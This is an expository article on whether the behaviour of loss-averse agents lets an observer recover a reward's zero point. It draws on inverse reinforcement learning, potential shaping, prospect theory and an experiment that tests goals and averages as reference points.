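# Recovering a reward's zero point from the behavior of loss-averse agents

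## Why behavior normally hides a reward's offset, and what loss aversion adds

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to what an agent does in each situation, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and infers the reward function that would explain its behavior. Economists use a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, to infer people's preferences from their decisions.

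An observer usually cannot tell from an agent's behavior where the zero of its reward lies. Adding 5 to every reward, or subtracting 100, does not change how an agent acts if it maximizes its average total. People seem to be different. They react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size, so for them some outcome must mark the border between the two. The choices of such a loss-averse agent may reveal that border, and perhaps also the zero of the agent's reward. Whether they do is first a mathematical question, and answering it starts with why ordinary behavior hides the zero.

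### Rewards, returns and policies

In a simple example, a bus company has two actions each month: run a bus or replace its engine. The engine has two states, good and worn. Running the bus on a good engine earns a reward of 6 and leaves the engine worn. Running it on a worn engine earns 1, and the engine stays worn. Replacing the engine earns 0, and the next month starts with a good one.

The company cares about later months too, but less. Its return is the discounted sum

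r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Practical problems usually have γ close to 1; here γ = 0.5 keeps the numbers round. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The state value V(s) is the return the company can expect from state s onward, and the action value Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterward.

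The best policy is to run the bus on a good engine and replace a worn one. A good engine is then worth 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, and a worn engine is worth 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. Running the bus one more month on a worn engine would be worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so replacing it is better by 1.

An observer doing inverse reinforcement learning sees what happens each month and learns how engines wear, but never sees the 6, the 1 or the 0. If the company always takes the best action, the observer learns very little about the reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good and so fits any behavior. Most modern work therefore assumes that the agent chooses with some noise, taking each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ), where σ measures the noise. Machine learning researchers usually derive this rule from a bonus for acting randomly, and economists usually derive it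 from shocks to the agent's preferences that only the agent sees. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two derivations lead to the same behavior.

Noise helps the observer, because the frequencies now carry information about size:

σ log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. If σ = 1 and the company replaces worn engines 73% of the time, the observer can conclude that the value of replacing is about 1 higher than the value of running. But the left side gives only the difference between the two action values, not the values themselves. Rawat and Rust (2026) stress this point in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields.

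### Why an offset changes nothing

Now add an offset c to every reward. Whatever course events take, the new return is

(r₀ + c) + γ(r₁ + c) + γ²(r₂ + c) + … = old return + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = old return + c/(1−γ).

Every possible future gains the same amount, so the average does too, and each state value rises by c/(1−γ) under every policy. For an action value, the agent collects c now and a discounted c/(1−γ) from the next state onward:

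new Q(s,a) = old Q(s,a) + c + γc/(1−γ) = old Q(s,a) + c/(1−γ).

The increase is the same for every action, so the differences between action values don't change. An agent that always picks the best action still picks the same one, and a noisy agent picks each action as often as before. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves the same result with a rescaled constant, where adding (1−γ)c to every reward raises every state value by c.

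With c = −5, the bus company's rewards become 1, −4 and −5. A good engine is worth −2, a worn one is worth −6, and continuing to run a worn engine is worth −7. Replacing the worn engine is still better by 1, so the company behaves exactly as before, even though it now loses money every other month and previously never had a losing month.

The offset belongs to a larger family of changes that behavior does not reveal. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the family in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ into

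r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path the added terms cancel in pairs. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts it, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change its starting state, so the ranking of its policies stays the same. Adding these terms is called potential shaping. The three also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than potential shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can lead to a suboptimal policy. A constant offset c is the special case of potential shaping in which every state has the same potential, Φ = −c/(1−γ), because then γΦ − Φ = c.

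The special case, a constant offset, is harder to detect than the rest of the family. Suppose the good engine has a potential of 2 and the worn engine 0. Running the bus on a good engine now gives a reward of 4, replacing a good engine gives −1, and either action on a worn engine gives 1. The company's behavior is the same as before. But suppose the supplier starts to deliver worn engines in place of good ones. Under the original rewards, the company should stop replacing engines, since running earns 1 more and both actions lead to a worn engine. Under the shaped rewards, it would be indifferent. This change in the environment can therefore separate these two reward functions, but it can't separate the original rewards from the version with 5 subtracted, in which running still earns 1 more than replacing.

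### What richer data can recover

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turned this into two theorems about noisy agents whose σ the observer knows. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and write down any numbers v(s) at all as the state values. Exactly one reward function produces that policy together with those state values:

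r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that may come next. The observed policy thus places no constraint on the state values. A count makes this plausible. The bus problem has four rewards, one for each action in each state, and the company's behavior supplies only two independent frequencies, one per state. Two numbers stay free.

The second theorem covers an observer who watches two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors, or in environments where actions have different effects. If the two problems differ enough, a condition Cao and colleagues call "value-distinguishing", the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. In the bus problem, a second company with a different discount factor is sufficient. The two companies' policies determine how much better a good engine is than a worn one,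 leaving only the offset unknown. Adding a constant to the reward shifts all of the first company's state values by one amount and all of the second's by another, so neither company's choices change. A third company would not help. To find the offset, someone would have to observe the agent's rewards directly, or its state value in at least one state.

A quantity is identified if, under the stated assumptions, only one value of it would fit unlimited behavioral data. Behavior can identify differences between rewards but not their offset. This is still the accepted position five years on. Rawat and Rust restate the theorem, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on shaping from finite problems to much more general ones. The same unidentified constant appears in neighboring fields. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that a player's noisy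 responses in a game fix that player's average rewards only up to a constant shift. In *IR³* (2026), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to models that respond to prompts, each prompt has its own free constant.

Asking the agent for its preferences directly doesn't help either. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what an observer could learn from unlimited data of several kinds, including comparisons between lotteries over whole sequences of events. As long as the agent judges the lotteries by their expected return, a constant offset doesn't change any comparison.

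In practice, economists get a definite answer by picking an "anchor" action in each state and assuming its reward is known, usually zero. The other rewards then follow from the policy. In John Rust's model of bus-engine replacement, a larger version of the example above, the anchor is replacing the engine. Kang calls the assumption a normalization, not a restriction, because it rules out no pattern of behavior. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and may give wrong predictions once the environment changes. Both points are right, but the second matters more for recovering the zero point. If the bus company's true rewards are 1, −4 and −5, an observer who sets replacement to zero will report 6, 1 and 0, which fit the behavior perfectly even though the observer chose the zero point.

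### The exception: agents that can stop

The proof relies on the offset being added at every step forever, whatever the agent does. That assumption fails if the agent can end the episode. Suppose the bus company can scrap the bus, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode, and that everything afterward is worth zero, as is conventional. With the original rewards, the company never scraps the bus, since even with a worn engine, continuing is worth 4. With an offset of −5, scrapping gives −5 once and nothing afterward, while running the bus forever from a worn engine is worth −6, so the company scraps the bus as soon as the engine wears out. The company starts to prefer scrapping when the offset c falls below −4, and at −4 it is indifferent. An observer who sees a scrapped bus and accepts the convention can therefore infer that the offset is −4 or lower.

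Potential shaping avoids the problem by requiring a potential of zero at the end. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that raising all the other potentials by k changes the reward of an ordinary step by −k(1−γ) but that of a final step by −k. An offset of c per step therefore leaves behavior unchanged only if the final step's reward rises by c/(1−γ), which is c for that step plus the discounted offsets for all the steps that will not happen. A plain offset adds only c to the final step. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how people choose routes and activities, accordingly treats constant shifts as harmless only where the episode's length is fixed or controlled.

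The effect is large enough to mislead researchers. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for programs that learn from demonstrations, includes a small environment where the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or enter a third and finish early. All rewards are +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Many programs wrongly give the end state a value of zero, so the sign of their learned rewards biases them toward stopping early or carrying on. Such a program can score well on one version only because its bias suits that version.

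Behavior can reveal an offset without loss aversion if the agent can stop and the value of stopping is known. If an agent that maximizes expected return cannot stop, or always stops after the same number of steps, its behavior does not reveal the offset.

### Prospect theory and the kink

The whole argument depends on that agent averaging its returns, because adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the average. The proof would fail at this step for an agent that applied a curved or bent function to its outcomes before averaging them.

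Prospect theory describes people as agents of roughly this kind. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979, after collecting answers to hypothetical choices between gambles. The standard economic theory, expected utility, has people weigh the total wealth they would end up with. In prospect theory they weigh changes. A gamble that pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ has the worth

Σ w(pᵢ) v(xᵢ − ρ),

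where ρ is the reference point, the outcome level that divides gains from losses, v is the gain-loss function and w turns probabilities into decision weights. Kahneman and Tversky thought that in simple experiments the reference point would usually be a person's current wealth, but they allowed for cases in which people measure from an expectation or an aspiration.

O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, describe three properties of the gain-loss function. First, it is zero at the reference point, which they call "really just a normalization". This concerns felt value and doesn't determine where the reward's zero is. Second, it shows diminishing sensitivity, so the step from 0 to 100 matters more than the step from 1,000 to 1,100, for losses as well as gains. This makes people cautious when every outcome is a gain and inclined to gamble when every outcome is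 a loss. Third, it shows loss aversion, meaning that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Probability weighting is separate and is represented by w. People overweight small probabilities, which helps explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

A common formula for the gain-loss function, with x measured from the reference point, is

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

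v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

with α between 0 and 1 and a loss aversion coefficient λ of at least 1. The smaller α is, the faster sensitivity fades. Tversky and Kahneman's version of 1992 gives losses an exponent of their own; with a shared exponent the function is exactly λ times as steep at a loss as at a gain of the same size. If α = 1, the function is just two straight lines, with slope 1 for gains and slope λ for losses, and they meet at the reference point in a kink. The kink has a slightly odd history. The conditions in the 1979 text do not require one, though a figure in the same paper suggests it, and most later research has assumed it. Loss aversion was also the part of the theory about which its inventors were least confident, according to O'Donoghue and Sprenger.

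Risk aversion over small stakes is still a good argument for the kink. A smooth utility function is nearly straight over a small range, so expected utility makes people almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are small. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that someone who maximizes expected utility and turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. A kink avoids this absurd conclusion. For λ = 2 and α = 1, and leaving probability weighting aside, the small bet is worth ½ × 110 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −45, so the agent refuses it, but the agent would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,100.

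If we now add $200 to every outcome, including that of refusing, the agent chooses between an even chance of $100 or $310 and a sure $200. An expected-return agent still prefers the bet by $5, as it did before. If the loss-averse agent's reference point has stayed at zero, it sees only gains, so it compares $205 with $200, and the added constant leads it to accept the bet it previously refused.

Real people's reference points may move, which complicates this. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between a further 500 for sure and an even chance of a further 1,000. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. The final amounts are identical, 1,500 for sure or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, yet most people took the sure amount in the first problem and the gamble in the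 second. Diminishing sensitivity is enough to explain this. Loss aversion plays no part, because neither problem mixes gains with losses. The answers suggest that people measured gains and losses from their wealth after the bonus, so their reference point had moved by the amount of the bonus. If an agent's reference point moves in step with whatever is added to all its outcomes, then xᵢ − ρ and the agent's behavior never change, and the kink doesn't reveal the offset. When rewards come one after another, what behavior reveals may also depend a good deal on whether the agent measures each reward against the reference point or only their total.

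## What "zero point" means and which zero behavior can reveal

"Zero point" can mean three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Suppose a worker got a bonus of 100 last year, expected the same this year, and got 80.

The written zero is the number 0 in whatever notation is used for the worker's reward. If the payroll office records the amount of the bonus, this year's reward is 80. If it records the change since last year, the same bonus is written as −20. The worker's behavior doesn't depend on which notation the office uses.

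The worker's reference point, below which outcomes count as losses, is a bonus of 100, so a bonus of 80 is a loss. The neutral level, at which an outcome is no better than nothing, is lower. If "nothing" means no bonus, the neutral level is 0, and 80 is far above it. The cut disappoints the worker, who is still better off with the 80 than without it.

A formula that O'Donoghue and Sprenger give for choices without risk shows how both can be true. They add the gain-loss function to an intrinsic utility u, which is all that an ordinary agent would care about:

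worth of x = u(x) + v(x − ρ).

Let u(x) = x, and let v have slope 1 for gains and slope 2 for losses. A bonus of 100 is then worth 100, a bonus of 80 is worth 80 − 2 × 20 = 40, and no bonus is worth 0 − 2 × 100 = −200. So a bonus of 80 is a loss, yet still better than no bonus by 240. The total crosses 0 at a bonus of about 67, but the worker's behavior doesn't change there, and adding a constant to u would move the crossing without changing any choice.

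*Bonus Payments and Reference Point Violations* reports that managers at a large multinational company were less satisfied, and performed worse afterward, when their bonus fell short of a natural standard for a fair one. The effects were weaker when managers did not learn how their bonus compared with that standard. Whether a bonus counts as a loss therefore depends on more than the amount of money.

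### Choices and the neutral level

The neutral level is the best candidate for a natural zero. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) compares pleasure and distress to heat and cold, which meet at a distinctive point that is neither. Someone who puts each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, will eventually report that both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same even when different temperatures produce it. Kahneman and colleagues think it is constant enough to match one person's experiences across time, and even to support comparisons between people.

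But this zero is about experience, and choices can be a poor guide to experience. In one of their examples, a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. By the next morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the two. An observer who saw only the choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good.

Ordinary memory produces milder versions of the same problem. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination for a random half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came before it, and it improved their overall rating of the procedure. When people choose which episode to repeat, they generally pick the one they remember most favorably, so they may choose the one with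 more total discomfort.

Researchers who need a neutral level therefore often ask people for it, and the answers depend heavily on the question. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects survey estimates that range from 0.56 to 6.05 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 10. In one British pilot survey, people on average put the point where life is no longer worth living at 1.26, and the balance between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30. They probably took death as the reference point for the first question and an absence of feeling either way for the second. The choice of neutral level matters a lot, because thirty more years at a wellbeing of 7 are worth 60 units if the neutral level is 5 and 150 units if it is 2.

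Research on language models faces the same problem. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how researchers asked models which of two conversations had made them happier and fitted utilities to the answers. They needed a further technique to locate an absolute zero on the fitted scale. *AI Wellbeing*, the Center for AI Safety's publication of the results, reports scores of +0.70 for coding and −0.33 for tedious work. Williams doubts that existing experiments of this kind adequately separate pleasure and displeasure from mere preference.

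Even when an agent is loss-averse, its behavior doesn't reveal which outcomes feel pleasant or unpleasant. The worker's kink is at a bonus of 100, and it would be there whether a bonus of 80 felt pleasant, unpleasant or neither.

### The argument from the kink to reward zero

The idea that loss aversion might reveal the zero of an agent's reward rests on a short argument:

1. The agent's gain-loss function has a kink.
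2. The kink affects what the agent chooses.
3. The kink is at a reward of zero.
4. Therefore the agent's choices reveal which reward is zero.

People's caution over small bets is decent evidence for a kink, although other explanations of that caution exist. Whether the kink affects choice depends on the gambles on offer. Suppose a gamble has two equally likely outcomes and the gain-loss function is made of two straight lines. If both outcomes are gains, or both are losses, the agent will accept 1 less in one outcome for 1 more in the other, just as an expected-return agent would. If one is a gain and the other a loss, the gain must grow by λ to make up for the loss growing by 1. An agent that only ever faces gains therefore behaves as if it had no kink.

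Researchers usually place the kink at zero by assumption. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated loss-averse agents by multiplying every reward below 0 by a constant. Under this assumption, an offset can change the agent's decisions, just as adding $200 to every outcome reversed the decision about the small bet when the reference point stayed at zero.

In economics, the zero often depends on how we choose to count outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky counted them as changes from current wealth, which puts the reference point at 0. For someone with 5,000 in savings, the same reference point is 5,000 if we count total wealth instead. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) therefore makes the reference point a separate parameter.

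Since the gain-loss function depends only on r − ρ, adding the same offset c to both changes nothing:

v((r + c) − (ρ + c)) = v(r − ρ).

An agent with rewards r and reference point ρ behaves identically to an agent with rewards r + c and reference point ρ + c, in every environment and at every level of noise. In the payroll office example, the possible bonuses in money are 100, 80 and 0, with a reference point of 100. Written as changes since last year, they are 0, −20 and −100, with a reference point of 0. Both notations describe the same worker, although only the second puts the kink at zero.

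The same trick works for any loss-averse agent, since choosing c = −ρ moves the kink to zero. We therefore learn nothing about the agent from the premise that its kink is at zero, because we can make that true by changing notation. The premise is informative only to someone who knows how the agent handles its numbers, such as an engineer who wrote both the reward function and a rule that triples negative rewards. That engineer knows where the kink is from the design, not from the agent's behavior.

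Schmidt and Zank (2010), in *Endogenizing Prospect Theory's Reference Point*, note that prospect theory's utility is a ratio scale, like length or weight, with only the unit left to choose. This does not provide a more meaningful zero, because the ratio scale comes only from the convention, mentioned earlier, of setting felt value to zero at the reference point. Charles-Cadogan (2026) adopts the same convention in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*.

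Schmidt and Zank object to a different assumption, that the theorist already knows where the reference point is. Without this knowledge, they argue, nobody could test prospect theory or apply it to a concrete choice. In their version, the agent's preferences determine the reference point, which is the outcome at which the agent is most sensitive to changes. This locates an outcome, such as a bonus of 100, but we can still choose whether to write that outcome as 100 or as 0.

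### Why the observer needs an independent scale

Suppose we grant that the kink is at reward zero. An observer who doesn't already know something about the rewards still can't find it.

If an agent with λ = 3 and a reference point of 0 applies the gain-loss function to each reward as it arrives, rewards of 2 and 0 stay the same and a reward of −1 becomes −3. The agent then maximizes the expected discounted sum of the transformed rewards. An expected-return agent with rewards of 2, 0 and −3 maximizes the same sum, so the two agents make the same choices. Chan and colleagues state the general result that applying a function f to every reward is equivalent to solving the original problem with f(r) as the reward.

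More data would not help. A change in the environment can expose some forms of potential shaping, but here the two agents agree in every environment, because at each step they are adding up the same numbers. Nor are they the only two that agree:

| λ | Reference point | Rewards | After the gain-loss function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no kink) | any | 2, 0, −3 | 2, 0, −3, up to a constant |
| 3 | 0 | 2, 0, −1 | 2, 0, −3 |
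| 1.5 | 0 | 2, 0, −2 | 2, 0, −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, 1, −0.5 | 0, −2, −5 |

The last row is the first shifted down by 2, which makes no difference as long as the agent can't end the episode early. In that row the best reward is exactly at the zero point, so no reward is a gain. An observer who sees only behavior can't distinguish this agent from one without loss aversion.

The simulations in *Human irrationality* are consistent with this. Chan and colleagues gave an observer the correct model of each agent and asked it to pick the true reward function from 64 candidates. Most of the biases they tried, such as optimism or short-sightedness, could make the agent's behavior more informative than a perfectly rational agent's. The one exception was the prospect-theoretic bias, probably because it only relabels the rewards, so the agent behaves like a rational one with different rewards. The list of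 candidates also gave the observer a scale in advance.

This ambiguity is one case of a much broader one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all the agent's biases. It proves that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest are absurd, such as one that gives the agent a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for everything else. Their result allows any planner, while here we allow only a kink of unknown size, but the observer still can't tell how much of the −3 comes from the reward and how much from the planner.

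Armstrong and Mindermann regard an unknown constant in the reward as unproblematic, because it doesn't change the order of the agent's preferences. That is right if we only want to know what the agent prefers. The division between reward and planner matters more, for instance to someone who wants to help the agent. The agent with λ = 3 refuses an even chance of 2 or −1 when it could have 0 for sure, because it values the gamble at ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5. If its true rewards are 2, 0 and −1 and its loss aversion is a mistake, refusing lowers its expected reward by 0.5, and a helper should perhaps accept on its behalf. If the true rewards are 2, 0 and −3, accepting would lower its expected reward by 0.5. The agent refuses in both cases, so a helper can't determine from its behavior whether to accept.

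Economists avoid much of this problem because their outcomes are usually amounts of money. Suppose the three outcomes are a gain of $2, no change and a loss of $1, and the agent's choices show that moving from −$1 to $0 matters 1.5 times as much as moving from $0 to $2. For an expected-return agent, the first move would matter only half as much as the second. The agent's utility must therefore be nonlinear in money somewhere between −$1 and $2, and a kink at $0 with λ = 3 would explain its choices.

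Three amounts are still too few to locate the kink. A reference point of −$0.50 with λ = 5 gives the outcomes values of 2.5, 0.5 and −2.5, which are the same distances apart as 2, 0 and −3. The observer would need choices over more closely spaced amounts to see where the slope changes. An experimenter can also add the same sum to every payoff and see which choices change.

The observer needs to know only the relative sizes of the outcomes, not the currency unit. The index of loss aversion that Köbberling and Wakker (2005) propose in *An Index of Loss Aversion* is the same in dollars as in cents. It separates loss aversion from two other sources of caution, probability weighting and what they call basic utility, meaning how much the money itself matters to the person. Basic utility remains a problem because it may have kinks of its own, which Schmidt and Zank warn can look like loss aversion.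 If the agent judges its total return rather than each reward, the fact that rewards add up can also provide a scale, without money.

From here on, "recovering the zero" means locating the reference point on a known outcome scale. For the worker, that means finding that losses begin at a bonus of 100, or equivalently at a change of 0 since last year.

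## Finding the reference point from choices between gambles

The most direct way to locate a reference point is to add a common shift Δ to every payoff of every option, vary Δ, and see at which values the agent rejects the gamble. Suppose the agent can have a sure Δ or an even chance of Δ + 2 or Δ − 1. At Δ = 0 this is the choice from the last section, where an agent with λ = 3 preferred a sure 0 to an even chance of 2 or −1. At Δ = 10 the agent chooses between a sure 10 and an even chance of 12 or 9.

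An expected-return agent takes the gamble at every level, because the gamble always pays 0.5 more on average. A loss-averse agent may refuse it at some levels, and those levels show where its losses begin. The experimenter must actually pay the common shift, because the method requires the payoffs to move while the reference point stays where it was. When the payroll office changed its notation, both moved together.

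### The gamble's advantage at each level

Take an agent whose gain-loss function is two straight lines (α = 1), and which treats probabilities at face value and always picks the better option. Write d = Δ − ρ for the distance between the sure amount and the reference point. The gamble's advantage over the sure amount is

A = ½v(d + 2) + ½v(d − 1) − v(d).

If d is 1 or more, all three outcomes are gains, and A = ½(d + 2) + ½(d − 1) − d = 0.5. If d is −2 or less, all three are losses, so each term is multiplied by λ and A = 0.5λ.

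Between these two regions the gamble mixes a gain with a loss. When the sure amount is a gain (d from 0 to 1),

A = ½(d + 2) + ½λ(d − 1) − d = 1 − λ/2 + ½(λ − 1)d.

When the sure amount is a loss (d from −2 to 0), the last term is −λd instead of −d, which gives

A = 1 − λ/2 − ½(λ − 1)d.

The two formulas differ only in the sign in front of d, so the advantage traces a V with equally steep arms and its lowest point at d = 0, where Δ = ρ. For λ = 3, the lowest point is −0.5. The advantage rises by 1 for each unit Δ moves away from ρ, until it reaches 0.5 on the gain side and 1.5 on the loss side.

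The agent rejects the gamble wherever A is negative, and for λ above 2 that is exactly where

|Δ − ρ| < (λ − 2)/(λ − 1).

When λ = 3, the agent rejects the gamble if the sure amount is within 0.5 of its reference point ρ. If ρ is 10, for example, the agent refuses the gamble when the sure amount is between 9.5 and 10.5 and accepts it otherwise. An observer who finds these two switching points can estimate both parameters. Their midpoint is ρ, and if h is half the distance between them, the loss aversion coefficient is λ = (2 − h)/(1 − h).

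This settles an ambiguity from the last section, where an agent with ρ = 0 and λ = 3 and another with ρ = −0.5 and λ = 5 had the same felt distances between −1, 0 and 2. Because those distances match, both agents refuse the gamble at Δ = 0. But the first refuses it when Δ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the second when Δ is between −1.25 and 0.25, so only the first refuses it at Δ = 0.4.

If λ is 2 or less, however, A never falls below zero, so the agent never strictly rejects the gamble and its choices look like those of an expected-return agent. A less generous gamble would reveal smaller values of λ. If the agent has an even chance of gaining g or losing l relative to the sure amount, it refuses at some level whenever λ exceeds g/l. For example, an even chance of Δ + 1.2 or Δ − 1 would reveal loss aversion for any λ above 1.2.

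The experimenter also has to try levels near the reference point, because the rejection range of the original gamble is always narrower than 2, however loss-averse the agent is. If the experimenter offers only levels far above ρ, the agent will accept every time. When λ is large, it is hard to estimate from the width, because h grows only from 0.75 to 0.9 as λ goes from 5 to 11.

Noise helps the observer here, as it did with the bus company. Rees-Jones and Wang (2022), in *An Approach to Testing Reference Points*, use this same gamble as an example and let the agent compare its advantage with a random number from a standard normal distribution. For straight lines, the agent then takes the gamble with these probabilities:

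| λ | All outcomes losses | Δ = ρ | All outcomes gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no kink) | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 60% | 69% |
| 2 | 84% | 50% | 69% |
| 3 | 93% | 31% | 69% |

Now there is a dip for every λ above 1, and with enough repeated choices an observer can find its lowest point even when λ is only 1.5. The observer can also work out λ from the levels on either side of the dip, if the noise is equally large for gains and losses. For λ = 3, probabilities of 93% and 69% correspond to advantages of 1.5 and 0.5, whose ratio is 3.

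### Curvature moves the switching points

The midpoint rule depends on the two lines being straight. Rees-Jones and Wang plot an example in which the gain-loss function also has diminishing sensitivity, with λ = 2 and an exponent α of 0.6. Without noise, such an agent rejects the gamble from about 0.04 below its reference point to about 1.01 above it. An observer who assumed straight lines would place the reference point 0.49 too high and estimate λ as 3.1 instead of 2.

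The range is lopsided because felt value rises fastest at the reference point. A small sure gain already provides the most valuable part of any gain, and the gamble puts that part at risk. When the sure amount is a small loss, the gamble offers a chance to avoid the most painful part of any loss.

Smaller stakes would reduce the error in ρ. With an even chance of Δ + 0.2 or Δ − 0.1, the rejection range shrinks to a tenth of its size, and the midpoint is off by only 0.05. The estimate of λ doesn't improve, because it depends on the width of the range relative to the stakes. If the agent is noisy, the observer also needs many more choices to see the dip, because the differences in felt value shrink to a quarter. Probability weighting can also move the midpoint.

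### A test that does not use the shape

Rees-Jones and Wang think that most attempts to find a reference point have this weakness. An experimenter who assumes a particular gain-loss function tests the reference point and the function together, and economists still argue about the function. Their own test uses only the fact, familiar from the payroll example, that moving all payoffs and the reference point by the same amount changes nothing for the agent. The probability of taking the gamble must therefore have the form

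P(gamble) = g(Δ − ρ),

where g can have almost any shape.

To use this, the experimenter needs a candidate for the reference point, such as a goal, and has to vary it independently of Δ. The experimenter can then plot the probability of taking the gamble as a contour map, with the candidate on the horizontal axis and Δ on the vertical axis. If the candidate is the true reference point, the contour lines are parallel and rise at 45 degrees. If people ignore the candidate and measure from something unrelated to it, only Δ matters and the lines are horizontal. If they have no reference point, the probability is the same everywhere on the map.

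The result depends on two assumptions about people. The first is that they value each outcome at u(x) + v(x − ρ), as the worker with the bonus did, weight these values by probability, and choose with some noise. Both u and v must be increasing, and v can't be a straight line. The weights may be the true probabilities, the person's beliefs about them, or prospect theory's decision weights.

The other assumption is that intrinsic utility, which Rees-Jones and Wang call direct utility, is locally linear. More exactly, a common shift must not change the difference in intrinsic utility between the two options. In the worked example, setting u(x) = x adds 0.5 to the gamble's advantage at every level, which raises the whole V without moving it sideways. For λ = 3, the lowest point rises from −0.5 to 0, so a noiseless agent would no longer refuse the gamble and the half-width formula would fail,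 but the contour lines would still run at 45 degrees. A curved u would raise the V by different amounts at different levels of Δ, which would bend the lines. This is a small worry over a range of a few dollars, because Rabin's argument about small bets implies that intrinsic utility is nearly linear there.

The test still works if people differ a great deal. Suppose some have a λ of 3, others a λ of 1.5, and others no reference point at all. Each person's probability of gambling either depends only on Δ − ρ or doesn't vary with Δ or ρ, so the average over all of them also depends only on Δ − ρ. The same holds if different people face different basic gambles. The experimenter only has to assign Δ and the candidate at random. However, the proof requires everyone who has a reference point to use the same candidate. If half the participants measured from their goal and half from zero, the average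 would depend on both Δ − goal and Δ, so it would generally not be a function of Δ − goal alone.

The test has two stages, both adapted from a 1996 method by the econometricians Yanqin Fan and Qi Li. In the first stage, Rees-Jones and Wang estimate the probability of gambling as a smooth function of Δ − candidate alone and check whether the estimate's errors still vary systematically with Δ and the candidate taken separately. If they do, the candidate fails. In the second stage, they check whether the function differs detectably from a constant, because a constant function would also pass the first stage. If it doesn't, the candidate also fails.

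### Goals and averages as candidates

The experiment ran in December 2020 and January 2021 with 1,001 members of an online panel of American households. Each made 20 choices between a sure amount and a coin flip, and one choice, picked at random, counted for real money. In one version the sure amount was $3.40 and the coin flip paid $2.00 or $4.80. All three amounts were then moved up or down by the same random amount, usually less than 50 cents.

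The instructions gave each participant a goal for the bonus and an average bonus, and asked them to imagine belonging to a group that had earned that average. Both numbers were random, with a mean of $3.40 and a standard deviation of 70 cents. One group of participants then saw their goal in large red type above every choice, a second group saw the average there, and a third saw neither number again.

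Rees-Jones and Wang tested both candidates in all three groups. Of the six combinations, only the goal passed, and only among people who saw it above every choice. In that group, the contour lines were visibly close to 45 degrees, and the estimated curve resembled the one that loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity predict. The goal failed in the two groups that saw it only once. The average failed in all three groups, including the one that saw it in red above every choice.

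All five failures came at the second stage. Every candidate would have passed the first stage, but in these five cases a constant probability of gambling fitted the data well enough (p-values from 0.16 to 0.69). The failures therefore mean that the experiment found no response to the candidate, and they aren't evidence for some other reference point. A lack of data is unlikely to explain them, because in simulations with only 300 people making four choices each, a true candidate typically passed 95.5% of the time and a false one 4%.

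The result for displayed goals is good evidence that a number chosen by an experimenter can serve as a reference point. The result for averages is weaker evidence that averages cannot. Rees-Jones and Wang point out that imagining a group may affect people less than belonging to one, and they suggest that the explicit goal in the instructions may have kept people from adopting the average as their goal. Display also mattered in a study of professional ski jumpers. *Varying reference-point salience* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2025) found that a qualifying rank affected later performance only when it was easy to see.

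Rees-Jones and Wang's paper is still a working paper, and Rees-Jones's publication list shows no journal version. Wang registered a follow-up, *Using Equivalent Offsets to Test Reference Dependence* (2025), which applies the approach to investments, paid effort and lotteries, with 1,400 planned participants. The registry lists no results.

### Why a constant stays hidden

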